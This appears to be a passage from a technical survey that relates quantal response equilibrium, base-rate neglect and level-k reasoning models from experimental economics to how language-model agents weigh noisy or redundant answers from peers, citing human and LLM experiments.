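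Breaks also helped the group. After a wrong cascade broke, the next one was correct in 21% of cases, while a correct cascade gave way to a wrong one in less than 6%. The player who broke a cascade was often supplying the only new information the group had received for several turns, though someone reading the log of guesses might have seen a stubborn player ignoring a clear majority.

### More weight on private signals than noise explains

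Noise doesn't fully explain these players' choices. When the earlier guesses and a player's own signal would have left a noise-free reasoner undecided, 85% of players followed their signal. Goeree and colleagues contrast this with the even split that logit choice predicts for an undecided player, but that exaggerates the gap, because a second player who allows for the first player's noise isn't undecided. With the paper's estimates of λ, the model predicts that such a player will follow their own signal about 61% to 64% of the time, which still leaves more than 20 percentage points unexplained.

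The researchers therefore added a parameter, α, for base-rate neglect, the tendency to give new evidence too much weight relative to prior information. A player with this tendency treats their private signal as α separate signals. Correct updating has α = 1. In log-odds, the player multiplies the contribution of their own signal by α and leaves that of earlier guesses unchanged.

Across all the data, the estimates were:

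| Model | λ | α | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 6.12 | 1 (fixed) | −3,650 |
| Noise and extra weight on own signal | 4.23 | 2.46 | −3,466 |

A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit, and an improvement of 184 from one extra parameter is very large. An α of 2.46 means players treated a signal that was right 67% of the time as if it were right 85% of the time. The extra weight was significant in all four combinations, with α between 1.67 and 2.97. A version in which players misjudge one another's noise improved the fit much less, and it added almost nothing once the model included α.

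The separate estimates of λ give another reason to prefer the model with α. In the model with noise alone, λ ranged from 4.4 to 11.4. The highest value came from sessions with mostly Caltech students, and Goeree and colleagues attribute it to the difference between Caltech and UCLA students. But λ also varied from 4.4 to 7.2 among the three combinations that used only UCLA students. When the model included α, those three estimates fell to between 3.5 and 4.1. One level of noise could then describe similar people playing different versions of the game, as a useful noise model should.

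The version published in 2007 also reports "strong evidence for overweighting of private information". In the 2004 paper, Goeree and colleagues note that the same finding could mean players underweighted what others had done. Either way, players discounted their peers' choices relative to their own signals by more than was justified. An analyst using a noise-free benchmark would have counted the whole discount as bias, including the justified part.

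### What λ measures in a language model

Random sampling is an obvious source of noise in a language model's choices. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens when it is below 1 and spreads probability out when it is above 1. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely token.

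Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, observe that this sampling rule has the same form as logit choice. The model's score for each token, called a logit, corresponds to expected payoff, and 1/temperature corresponds to λ. If the scores were proportional to expected payoffs, halving the temperature would double λ. But they need not be, and a model that reasons before answering makes many random draws before it reaches its choice.

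To test the connection, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 400 problems about which of two boxes a ball had come from, 20 times each at three temperatures. The model wrote out brief calculations before answering. Its choices followed the evidence less closely as the temperature rose, as the noise model predicts. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised the fitted λ by a factor of about 1.5, though the margins of error were wide enough to include a factor of 2.

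With newer models, randomness in sampling may have little effect on the final choice. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six models play a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Foster reworded and reordered the options, then repeated each version of the prompt. With reasoning switched on and a temperature of 1, Gemma 4 gave the same answer all 40 times in 65 of 72 versions with unequal payoffs. When the payoffs were balanced, it chose the first-listed option in all 1,440 replies.

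Averaged over the different orders, those 1,440 replies look like tosses of a fair coin. A logit model fitted to the average would treat Gemma 4's choices as random, although anyone who knew the order of the options could have predicted every one. Goeree and colleagues' model also assumes that players' errors are independent. Three copies of a model that all favour the first option will make the same error if they see the options in the same order, so their agreement deserves less weight than the noise model would give it.

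The fitted λ can also reflect faults unrelated to the model's choices. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew several of their estimates after finding that when some models ran out of tokens and returned nothing, their software had silently filled in a fixed move. In one game, this happened in 99.5% of Kimi K2's turns, so the λ they had reported for it described the software. Even with valid responses, λ combined the model's preferences with the effect of the sampling temperature. A small test of Claude Haiku 4.5 at four temperatures could not separate the two, and the researchers conclude that doing so would require access to the token scores.

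Any estimate of λ also depends on what the analyst assumes the agent believes. *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) fitted logit choice to four open-weight models, assuming that each expected its opponent to choose at random. Three of them followed payoff differences about twice as closely as people did. The fit measures how consistently a model responds to that assumed belief, but doesn't test whether the model allows for other players' mistakes, as QRE requires. If the assumed belief is wrong, some sensible choices will look like noise.

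A high λ doesn't make a peer reliable either, because a model can make the same mistake consistently. On one of Huang and colleagues' mathematics questions, GPT-4o-mini chose the wrong option 19 times out of 20 at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, it chose the right one 4 times out of 20.

Some noise can even be useful when an agent can ask a peer more than once, because repeated answers reveal how strong the peer's evidence is. A noisy adviser whose evidence favors selling will sometimes say "buy" if that evidence is slight but rarely if it is overwhelming, whereas a perfectly consistent adviser says "sell" in both cases. In Huang and colleagues' tests, single answers were best at a temperature of 0, but majority votes of three or five answers were better at higher temperatures.

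An agent that sees only one answer from each peer can't learn this way. It usually doesn't know its peers' temperature, or how often they would change their answers if they reasoned through the question again. QRE assumes the agent knows how noisy its peers are. In practice the agent has to estimate this, and with a wrong estimate it will give their answers the wrong weight even if it applies Bayes' rule correctly.

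## Wrong beliefs about how often peers err

An agent can allow for its peers' mistakes and still be wrong about how many they make. Weizsäcker (2003), in *Ignoring the rationality of others*, modelled this by giving each player two numbers, the player's own choice sensitivity, λ, and an attributed sensitivity, which is the λ that the player believes the opponent has.

### A player's own noise and the noise it expects

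The information-cascade game shows what a wrong attributed sensitivity does. Suppose signals are right 2/3 of the time and every player has λ = 5. The first player guesses A, and the second player, whose own signal favours B, has to decide how much that guess is worth:

| λ that the second player attributes to the first | Belief in A from the guess alone | Peer weight | Chance that the second player follows |
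|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 55% | 0.46 | 24% |
| 5 (correct) | 61% | 1 | 36% |
| 10 | 66% | 1.39 | 47% |
| No noise | 67% | 1.50 | 50% |

All five players in the table apply Bayes' rule correctly and are equally noisy. They differ only in what they believe about the first player. A player who overestimates how noisy the first player is gives that player's guess too little weight. A player who assumes that nobody makes mistakes gives it 50% more weight than they should.

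When all the players come from one pool, the average player's sensitivity (λ) is also the average opponent's, so rational players would, on average, attribute to their opponents the same λ they have themselves. When agents run different models, the λ an agent attributes to a peer should match the peer's true λ. A careful model paired with an erratic one should therefore assume that its peer's λ is much lower than its own. A gap between the attributed and true λ is miscalibration only if the agent had enough information to make a better estimate.

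Weizsäcker fitted two versions of the model to three experimental data sets on two-person games, letting both numbers vary from player to player. On average, people played as if they significantly underestimated their opponents' rationality.

In some games, this error produces choices that can't arise when players correctly anticipate each other's noise. In the earlier example of two places, the first pays 1.25 minus the probability that the other person goes there, and the second always pays 0.5. With λ = 5 and correct expectations, people go to the first place 64% of the time. A player who thinks the other person chooses at random expects the first place to pay 0.75 and goes there 78% of the time.

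Suppose a large pool of people play this game with random partners and choose the first place 78% of the time. With logit noise and correct beliefs, no value of λ gives that figure. When more than 75% of people choose the first place, it has a lower expected payoff than the second, so people who knew this would choose the second more than half the time.

### The objection that noise can fit anything

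That argument assumes that noisy choosers pick the better option more often than the worse one. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok objected that QRE can fit the data from any single game if its noise is unrestricted. In the two-place game, suppose people have correct beliefs and λ = 5, but lean towards the first place as if it paid an extra 0.28. They will then choose it 78% of the time, exactly as they would if they instead believed the others chose at random.

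Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) reply in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* by restricting how players may respond to payoffs. In a "regular" QRE, players choose every option at least occasionally, and their choice probabilities change smoothly as payoffs change. They choose an option more often if its payoff rises while the others stay the same, and they choose better options more often than worse ones. These conditions don't require the logit formula. *S Equilibrium* (2023) plots the difference. As λ rises, logit noise traces a single curve through the possible choice frequencies, while all regular forms of noise together cover a wider region. In the two-place game, that region runs from 50% to 75%, so a frequency of 78% would refute regular QRE.

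Data can therefore contradict regular QRE, but a contradiction doesn't show whether the beliefs are wrong or the noise is irregular. Language models can favour options for reasons unrelated to payoff. Foster, for example, found that Gemma 4 always chose the first-listed option in a balanced game. If a model chooses the first-listed place 78% of the time, researchers should swap the order of the places before concluding that the model misjudges its partner.

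### Players who differ in noise

In Weizsäcker's model, each player has a single estimate of their opponent's sensitivity. In a real group, some members choose carefully and others nearly at random, so a player needs a belief about the whole mix. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, compared two assumptions about this belief. In heterogeneous QRE, players differ in sensitivity (λ) and everyone knows the true distribution. In truncated QRE, players know the relative numbers of the less sensitive types but don't realise that types above some limit exist. The limit rises with a player's own λ, so more sensitive players have more accurate beliefs.

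For example, suppose a third of the players in the cascade game have λ = 0, a third have 5 and a third have 10. The first guess is then right 59% of the time. Under a version of truncated QRE in which players recognise only types less sensitive than themselves, a player with λ = 10 thinks the first player is equally likely to have λ = 0 or 5. That player expects the guess to be right 56% of the time and gives it a peer weight of 0.63. A player with λ = 5 thinks everyone else is guessing at random, and gives it no weight. (If every type except the random one becomes perfectly sensitive, this version turns into the cognitive hierarchy, a model of levels of reasoning.)

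Rogers and colleagues offer several reasons why people might think this way. People are often overconfident about their relative skill. A player who could predict a more skilled player's choice would usually want to make the same choice, and so would be just as skilled. Thinking through more types of player also takes effort, and the benefit may be small.

They tested the models on 74 students at Caltech and UCLA, who played 17 games once each, without private information, and a betting game for 25 rounds. The betting game has four equally likely states. If both players bet, they receive these payoffs:

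| State | Player 1 receives | Player 2 receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 67 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 63 |
| C | 55 | 15 |
| D | 19 | 51 |

If either declines, each gets 36 on average. Player 1 learns only whether the state is in {A, B} or {C, D}. Player 2 learns the state if it is A or D, and otherwise learns only that it is B or C.

In state A, player 2 should decline. When player 1 knows that the state is A or B, betting can pay off only in A, where player 2 won't bet, so player 1 should decline too. When player 2 knows that the state is B or C, they should then expect a bet to go ahead only in C, where they lose. If player 2 declines in B and C, player 1 should decline in C and D. Two rational players will therefore never bet against each other if each is confident enough that the other is rational, that the other believes the same of them, and so on through these steps.

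The students made few mistakes when they needed no beliefs about the other player. Player 2 bet only 5.5% of the time in state A and 96.7% of the time in state D, where betting can't hurt. But when player 2 knew only that the state was B or C, they bet about 45% of the time. Betting declined slowly over the rounds.

Ordinary QRE explains all this with one amount of noise. It fits the bets in the uncertain states only with a λ of 0.23, which is so low that it predicts far too many mistakes in the obvious states, with 12.9% betting in A and only 78.7% in D. Truncated QRE predicts 4.8% and 95.2%. Its fitted λ averages about 2.6, eleven times as high, because wrong beliefs about the opponent can explain many of the bets that ordinary QRE attributes to noise.

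| Model | Beliefs about others' noise | Log-likelihood, 17 games fitted together | Log-likelihood, betting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QRE | Correct | −1,192 | −1,052 |
| Heterogeneous QRE | Correct | −1,183 | −1,052 |
| Truncated QRE | Underestimate others' sensitivity | −1,164 | −1,024 |

Letting players differ in noise while keeping their beliefs correct improved the fit slightly in the 17 games and not at all in the betting game. Letting them underestimate one another improved it more. Part of that gain may come from the assumed distribution of λ, which Rogers and colleagues made uniform in heterogeneous QRE and Poisson in truncated QRE. In some games, correct beliefs fitted about as well as wrong ones, so the experiments don't support a general rule that people underestimate others.

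The betting game suggests that studies of language-model agents would benefit from including questions whose best answer doesn't depend on the peer. If an agent answers those consistently but seldom follows a good peer on the other questions, it is probably not just noisy.

### Noise in beliefs as well as in choices

A player's beliefs about others have so far been wrong but steady, but they may also vary over time. Friedman (2022), in *Stochastic Equilibria*, modelled players who always choose the best option given their current beliefs, which vary randomly around the truth. This model can predict much the same choices as QRE, in which only the choices are noisy.

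In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2025) asked people for their beliefs as well as their choices to separate the two kinds of noise. In their games, player 1 chooses up or down and player 2 chooses left or right. Player 2 earns 20 by choosing right against up or left against down. Player 1 earns 20 by choosing down against right and X by choosing up against left, where X takes six values between 1 and 80. They prove that QRE and the noisy-belief model allow exactly the same sets of choice frequencies in these games, so data on choices alone could not distinguish the two models.

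In the main treatment, 110 students first played each game twice. They then saw each game five more times. Each time, before choosing again, they stated the probability that a randomly selected opponent from the first stage had chosen a particular option. They were paid for accurate beliefs and received no feedback, so they had nothing new to learn from. Even so, a typical student's highest and lowest answers to the same question were 23 percentage points apart.

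The students' choices changed along with their stated beliefs, which suggests that careless reporting explains at most part of that variation. Among player 2s, when the stated belief was one percentage point higher, the probability of choosing an option differed by 0.4 to 1 percentage point. This held even among beliefs that all favoured the same choice.

Friedman and Ward then removed each kind of noise in turn. To remove the noise in beliefs, they replaced each student's five reports on a game with the median. To remove the noise in choices, they assumed that the student always chose the best option given the belief just reported. These are the average gaps between predicted and actual choice frequencies:

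| Noise left in the model | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 11 points | 13 points |
| Beliefs only | 11 points | 16 points |
| Random choice, for comparison | 36 points | 41 points |

Noise in an agent's beliefs and noise in its choices explain the data about equally well, so a low fitted λ may come from an agent that acts faithfully on unsteady beliefs.

The experiment also tested the conditions behind regular QRE. Within the limits of the tests, the students chose an option more often as its expected payoff rose, and chose the better option more often than the worse one. Their beliefs moved in the right direction when X changed but were systematically wrong, which contradicts QRE's assumption that players know how others choose. People can thus respond sensibly to their beliefs and still give their opponents the wrong weight.

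A model that allows for both kinds of noise is harder to refute unless the experimenter also collects beliefs. With X at 80, regular QRE permits 15% of all possible combinations of choice frequencies, while a model with both kinds of noise permits 51%.

### What choices alone cannot reveal

Even with steady beliefs and regular noise, a record of choices leaves one question open. Consider an agent that disagrees with a peer on a two-option question. Let x_own be the strength of the agent's own evidence and x_peer the strength of the peer's answer, both in log-odds. The agent gives them weights w_own and w_peer, where 1 is correct for each. Its log-odds of following the peer are

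λ(w_peer·x_peer − w_own·x_own),

where λ is now its sensitivity to log-odds instead of payoffs.

An experimenter who varies both kinds of evidence and records the choices can estimate λw_peer and λw_own, and dividing one by the other gives the ratio of the weights. Choice data alone can't determine the weights themselves, however much of it there is, because doubling both weights and halving λ would leave every choice probability unchanged.

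Suppose the two estimates are 0.6 and 1.5. The agent's own evidence makes it 80% likely to be right, and a peer that is right 90% of the time disagrees. The peer's answer is then 69% likely to be correct, but the agent follows it only 32% of the time. At least three different agents would do this:

| Agent | λ | w_own | w_peer | Confidence in its own answer before seeing the peer's | Belief in the peer's answer afterwards |
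|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underrates the peer | 1.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 80% | 38% |
| Overrates itself | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1 | 97% | 22% |
| Does some of both | 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 89% | 32% |

The agents would also match each other on every other question, however strong the evidence. Yet their peer weights range from 0.4 to 1, and the agent that overrates itself treats its peer's answer exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Because of the same ambiguity, Goeree and colleagues could not tell whether players in their cascade experiment overweighted their own signals or underweighted others' actions.

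The ratio is enough to predict when an agent will follow its peer. All three agents need a peer that is right 97% of the time before they follow it half the time. The fixes differ, however. A clearer statement of the peer's track record might help the agent that underrates its peer, but it would not help the one that overrates itself, which already uses the track record correctly and needs a better estimate of its own accuracy.

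If the experiment never varies the evidence, even the ratio can't be estimated. When the agent is always 80% sure and its peer is always 90% reliable, we can measure only how often the agent followed its peer, and a fixed preference for its own answer would explain that rate equally well.

### Ways to break the tie

The most direct remedy is to measure the agent's confidence before it sees the peer's answer. In the example, the three agents would report 80%, 97% and 89%. The experimenter can compare those reports with how often the agents are right when they work alone, which is 80% of the time, and see that the one reporting 97% is overrating itself.

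A single report may be a poor measure, though, if the agent's confidence varies as much as the students' beliefs did. An experimenter who uses noisy reports as x_own will tend to underestimate how much the agent relies on its own evidence, and so overestimate the peer's relative weight. Averaging several reports reduces this error.

Another remedy is to add a signal of known strength, such as an instrument reading that the prompt describes as right 75% of the time. The fit then gives a third number, λ times the weight on the instrument. If the agent uses the instrument correctly, that weight is 1 and the third number equals λ. A value of 1.5 would identify the agent that underrates its peer, and 0.6 the one that overrates itself. The experimenter has to check that the agent uses such signals correctly, because some models don't. In Shao and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Luna moved only 28% as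 far as it should have, even though it had all the numbers. The extra signal is needed even when agents know how accurate their private signals are. Players in the cascade experiment knew this exactly, and the ambiguity remained.

The experimenter can also ask the agent, after it has seen the peer's answer, how likely that answer is to be correct. Comparing this with the agent's earlier confidence shows how far the peer's answer moved its log-odds. But asking can change behaviour. In Friedman and Ward's experiment, player 1s chose differently once they had to state beliefs, while a control group that played both stages without stating any did not change. With a language model, the experimenter can ask a separate copy that has seen the same prompt, so the question can't affect the original choice. The copy's stated belief may still differ from whatever guided that choice, so it helps to check,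 as Friedman and Ward did, that changes in stated beliefs predict changes in choices.

In the cascade experiment in *Fragility of information cascades*, participants reported their beliefs, and the more identical guesses they saw, the more strongly they believed in the option those guesses favoured. In the noise-free theory, guesses made after a cascade has started carry no information, so belief should stop rising. Stated beliefs show whether a player is still counting each new guess as evidence. Choices can't show this, because the player would follow a long line of identical guesses either way. Some rise in belief is justified if the earlier players were noisy, because each of them could have broken the cascade and didn't, but a belief that rises as if every guess were an independent signal is too strong.

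## Levels of reasoning about what peers already know

An agent can know exactly how noisy its peers are and still misjudge their answers if it doesn't account for their having read one another's. Nine matching answers are strong evidence if the peers worked alone, but much weaker evidence if most of them followed the first two. Level-k models describe how far a player reasons about what others know and believe.

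### Level-k and cognitive hierarchies

In a guessing game that Rosemarie Nagel studied in 1995, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who assumes that the others pick at random expects an average of 50 and guesses 33. A player who expects the others to guess 33 guesses 22. With further steps the guesses approach 0, which is what everyone would pick if all players reasoned perfectly and expected the others to do the same.

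A level-k model sorts players by how many steps of reasoning they take about others. A level-0 player takes none, and researchers usually assume that such a player chooses at random. Each player above level 0 thinks that all the others are exactly one level lower and makes the best choice against them, so a level-1 player responds to level-0 players and a level-2 player responds to level-1 players. In a cognitive hierarchy model, players instead believe that the others are spread over all the lower levels, so a level-3 player expects a mix of levels 0, 1 and 2.

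When agents answer questions, the same levels of reasoning determine how much weight they give their peers. A level-1 agent thinks its peers answer at random, so it ignores them and relies on its own evidence. A level-2 agent thinks its peers are at level 1, each reporting only its own evidence. It therefore counts every answer as new evidence, even answers that peers copied from one another, and follows its peers too readily.

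Reasoning at either level can be sound, because some peers guess and others answer independently. A level-2 agent is miscalibrated only when its peers have read one another's answers and it had enough information to realise this.

### Nine identical answers

Suppose ten agents play the information-cascade game without noise. Each agent's signal is right 70% of the time, and an undecided agent follows its own signal. The first nine agents answer A, but the tenth agent's signal favours B.

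The cascade starts with the third agent, so only the first two answers reveal signals. The tenth agent therefore has evidence of two signals for A and one for B, and should be 70% confident in A.

A level-2 agent counts nine signals for A and one for B. Each of the eight extra signals for A multiplies the odds by 7/3, which gives a confidence of 99.9%. The nine answers have moved its log-odds 4.5 times as far as they should, but it still answers A, as it would with the correct confidence.

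A stronger private signal separates the two. Suppose the tenth agent's signal is right 95% of the time, while the others' are still right 70% of the time:

| Tenth agent | Belief in A with a 70% signal for B | Answer | Belief in A with a 95% signal for B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 30% | B | 5% | B |
| Correct | 70% | A | 22% | B |
| Level 2 | 99.9% | A | 99.1% | A |

With the weaker signal, only the level-1 agent chooses differently from the other two, and with the stronger signal, only the level-2 agent does. An experimenter who records only choices therefore needs both signals to tell all three agents apart. Asking the agents how confident they are would distinguish them with either signal alone.

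A level-3 agent gets this example right because it expects level-2 peers to join the crowd from the third agent on, so it gives no weight to the last seven answers. A cognitive hierarchy can reduce the level-2 error. If the tenth agent believes that 40% of its peers guess at random and 60% report their own signals, it expects each answer to be right 62% of the time. It then puts the probability of A at 97% with the weaker signal and 81% with the stronger one, so it still follows the crowd when it shouldn't.

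### How people handle repeated evidence

Economists call the level-2 error redundancy neglect. *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2018) used an addition task to measure how common it is. Each of 168 students at University College London received a private number, the difference between heads and tails in 100 simulated coin flips. Players had to enter the sum of their own number and the private numbers of everyone who had moved before them. They could see all the earlier entries, but not the other players' private numbers. A correct entry earned £24, and each unit of error reduced the payment by 25p.

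In half the sessions, players moved one at a time. The previous entry should then include every earlier number, so a player only has to add their own.

In the other half, players moved four at a time, which made the sum harder from the third round on. Each of the four second-round entries should include all four first-round numbers, so adding up the second-round entries counts every first-round number four times. Third-round players have to subtract three times the first-round total to correct for this, and they did so in 35% of cases.

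A level-1 player enters only their own number, and a level-2 player adds it to every entry on the screen. The table gives the share of entries that matched each rule from the fourth round on, with average earnings over the whole game:

| | One at a time | Four at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Own number only (level 1) | 7% | 2% |
| Own number plus all earlier entries (level 2) | 4% | 23% |
| Correct rule, if everyone else uses it | 75% | 10% |
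| Average earnings | £18.25 | £14.93 |
| Earnings from entering only one's own number | £16.99 | £18.32 |

Players who moved four at a time would have earned more, on average, by ignoring everyone else. About two thirds of their later entries matched none of these rules, but most of the errors were in the direction that redundancy neglect predicts. By the sixth round, the first-round numbers had about 20 times as much influence on entries as they should have.

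In one of these games, two players should have entered −18 and −16 in the third round but entered −98 and −96, exactly what the level-2 rule gives. By the sixth round, three of the four entries were below −1,600, although none of the right answers was below −30. The worst entry, −2,046, came from a player who applied the correct rule, including the subtraction, to the others' wrong entries. That player reasoned correctly about what the others should have done but did not account for their mistakes.

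Debates between language models resemble the version in which four people move at once, because several agents answer at the same time and then read one another's answers. Suppose three agents each have independent evidence that makes the same answer 70% likely, and each states its confidence. After one exchange, each should be 93% sure. If they then treat one another's updated confidence as new evidence, a second exchange makes them 99.95% sure, even though their underlying evidence hasn't changed.

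Kübler and Weizsäcker had already reported redundancy neglect in a 2004 experiment on social learning. Their statistical model extends attributed sensitivity by giving each player a belief about the λ that earlier players attribute to the players before them, and so on. A level-1 player thinks earlier players have a λ of 0. A level-2 player thinks earlier players choose well but regard everyone before them as choosing at random.

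Eyster and colleagues fitted a simplified version to their own data. When players moved one at a time, each further step of reasoning improved the fit significantly, up to the five they tried. When players moved four at a time, nearly all the improvement came from the first three steps. QRE, which assumes players have correct beliefs about noise, fitted better than a noisy level-2 model when players moved one at a time, but worse when they moved four at a time. Students from the same university therefore appeared to reason deeply or shallowly depending on who could see whose entries.

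Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2021) found a different error in *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence*. In their experiment, people took turns stating what they believed a good was worth, after seeing a private signal and all the earlier statements. The data fitted a model of overconfidence and contradicted redundancy neglect. Overconfident players give their own information too much weight relative to other people's.

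The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Angrisani and colleagues' players moved one at a time. When Eyster and colleagues' players did the same, few added up all the earlier entries, though those who missed the target usually overshot it. The addition task also leaves little room for overconfidence, because its rules count every number equally. With real evidence, people have to judge its quality, and they may overrate their own. Someone who overrates their own evidence and also adds up all the earlier answers could give each peer's answer too little weight and still count too many of them.

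### Whether language models can reason to a given depth

Researchers have also fitted these models to language models' choices. A fitted level means little unless different levels lead to different choices, and in many standard games they don't. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, give the example of two players who each claim items from a shared pool and get nothing if their claims overlap. If a level-0 player claims some of the items, a level-1 player claims the rest. A level-2 player claims what the level-1 player leaves, which is the same set the level-0 player claimed.

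Zhang and Sarkar built four games that avoid this problem up to at least level 9. In one, each of two players asks for an amount from 50 to 70 and receives it. A player who asks for 2 less than the other earns a bonus of 24, and a player who asks for 1 less earns 8. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and so on. The other games were an auction, a bargaining game called Nash demand, and a five-player ring game. In the ring game, the best choice goes up at some levels and down at others, so a model can't succeed by subtracting the same amount each time.

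They tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned. In the other, the model saw 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to work this out. These are the shares of correct choices, using the least noisy past moves:

| Game | Opponent described: Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek | Opponent described: Sonnet | Past moves only: all four models |
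|---|---|---|---|
| Requests from 50 to 70 | 89–91% | 49% | 81–91% |
| Five-player ring | 71–87% | 41% | 55–66% |
| Auction | 88–93% | 54% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand | 84–88% | 49% | 1–3% |

Sonnet was within one level of the right answer in at least 91% of cases. It calculated the best responses correctly but stopped a step too early. When the models had only past moves to go on, they often reasoned several steps beyond the one they needed against a level-0 opponent.

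The experiment shows how deeply the models can reason when a task calls for it, but they may not reason as deeply unprompted. The results with past moves are probably the better guide to an agent in a debate, since it seldom has a description of how its peers reached their answers. A prompt could supply that description by stating who had read whose answers.

### One model, many fitted levels

If depth of reasoning were a stable trait, a language model's fitted level should be similar across games. In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of this idea discussed here, with 22 language models and 13 games. They ran each game 30 times and estimated each language model's average level by fitting truncated QRE, the model in which players underestimate one another's sensitivity.

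GPT-o1's estimates ranged from 0.07 in a version of the prisoner's dilemma to 4.74 in a competitive game. DeepSeek-R1's ranged from 0.08 in that same competitive game to 4.23 in another game. Asking Claude 3 Opus to reason step by step raised its estimate from 1.13 to 4.26 in the competitive game but lowered it from 3.39 to 0.27 in a cooperative one.

Some of this variation probably comes from the method. Jia and colleagues estimated two parameters separately for each game, the average level and a factor that converts levels into sensitivity. In a symmetric game with two options, 30 plays give only one frequency, which isn't enough to determine both. Six models also had the same estimate, 4.225, in one game, probably because they had all made the same choice every time. The shared estimate would then reflect the limits of the fit more than an equal depth of reasoning.

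Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that models do stay at one level of reasoning, at least within a game. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in a ten-round public goods game. Each round, four players receive 20 tokens each and choose how many to put in a common pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing a token loses the contributor 0.6 tokens but benefits the group as a whole. People start by contributing about half their tokens, then cut back by about 0.9 tokens a round. At every model size, the average contribution rose by 0.1 to 0.2 tokens a round.

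Teo infers that a model picks a level of reasoning to suit the type of game and doesn't revise it as the game unfolds. But a model that tends to cooperate would also keep contributing. The players in each group were copies of one model, so there may have been no selfish players to prompt the others to cut back. When Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model how much others gave on average, it contributed 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each extra token in that average, much as people do. The study is a working draft that covers one family of older models. Teo also cites a benchmark of more capable models in which some stopped cooperating in the last round.

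Teo also had the models play the guessing game. The 32-billion-parameter model guessed 44.44 at every temperature. That is less than one step from a starting point of 50, but exactly two steps from 100, since two thirds of two thirds of 100 is 44.44. Its level therefore depends on the starting point the analyst assumes for level-0 players. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 44.5 when Teo stored its parameters with 8 bits each, and 0.91 with 4 bits. Starting from 50, a guess of 0.91 would put the model at about level 10, but compressing it probably didn't make it reason more deeply.

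### Cooperation that looks like random choice

Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *CHBench*, came closest to testing how input from a peer affects a model's level. Six models played 15 two-player games for 30 rounds each. In one condition, a player could consult an adviser running the same model before it chose. The prompt described the adviser as "highly intelligent and always eager to help". In another condition, the player saw the results of all the previous rounds. The average levels from the level-k fit were:

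| Model | Alone | With past results | With adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.13 | 1.54 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.18 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.05 | 1.09 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 | 1.03 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-max | 0.68 | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.66 | 1.46 | 0.95 |

Past results raised the reasoning level of every model, while advice lowered it for every model except DeepSeek. A cognitive hierarchy fit showed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues suggest that players may have adopted their advisers' suggestions and become more cooperative.

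That could lower a fitted level without making a model's reasoning shallower. In a prisoner's dilemma, one of the games they used, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, so every player above level 0 should defect. A model that cooperates deliberately therefore looks like a level-0 player choosing at random. The game also can't separate level 1 from level 3, because both defect. The models had to reply with a single number and no explanation, which may have kept their levels low in every condition.

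Fits of λ have the same problem. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had seven models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models cooperated in about 90% of valid responses, yet every λ that could be estimated was practically 0, the value for random choice. The formula assumed that players cared almost entirely about their immediate payoff, so it could describe players who consistently gave up that payoff only as choosing at random.

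In their bluffing game, each player sees a private number and claims a number at least as high, which the opponent can challenge. Five models gave enough valid answers to estimate λ, which ranged from 0.53 to 1.11. GPT-4o-mini had the highest λ and bluffed least. But a fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted choices left out of the fit at least as well as QRE did. When the researchers replaced the story about claims and challenges with a plainer description of the rules, GPT-4o-mini's rate of bluffing on low numbers rose from 8% to at least 65%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%.

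Newer models don't seem to fit QRE well either. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, collected 201,600 decisions from six versions of GPT-5 in 12 games with two options per player. They measured the gap between predicted and observed play with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect fit. For ordinary QRE, the average gap was 0.009 for people and 0.243 for pairs of language models. Their version, which allows the players' choices to be correlated, reduced the gaps to 0.004 and 0.235. It barely improved the fit for language models, even though it has four adjustable parameters per game to describe only three independent frequencies and was tested on the same data used to fit it.

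### From games to peers' answers

None of these studies measured how the same models treat peers' answers to questions that have a correct answer, so they can't show whether a model that plays at level 1 tends to ignore its peers, or whether one that plays at level 2 counts copied answers as new. The advisers in Liu and colleagues' study did influence the players, but a lower fitted level could mean that a player followed good advice, followed bad advice or became less consistent.

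The connection may not be strong. If one model's fitted level can range from 0.07 to 4.74 across games, its score from one game is a poor predictor of how it will behave in a debate. Models can also over-count for reasons unrelated to depth. A level-2 agent over-counts because it believes its peers answered independently, but Claude Haiku 5.5 over-counted copies in Shao and colleagues' experiment even though the prompt told it how the reports depended on each other.

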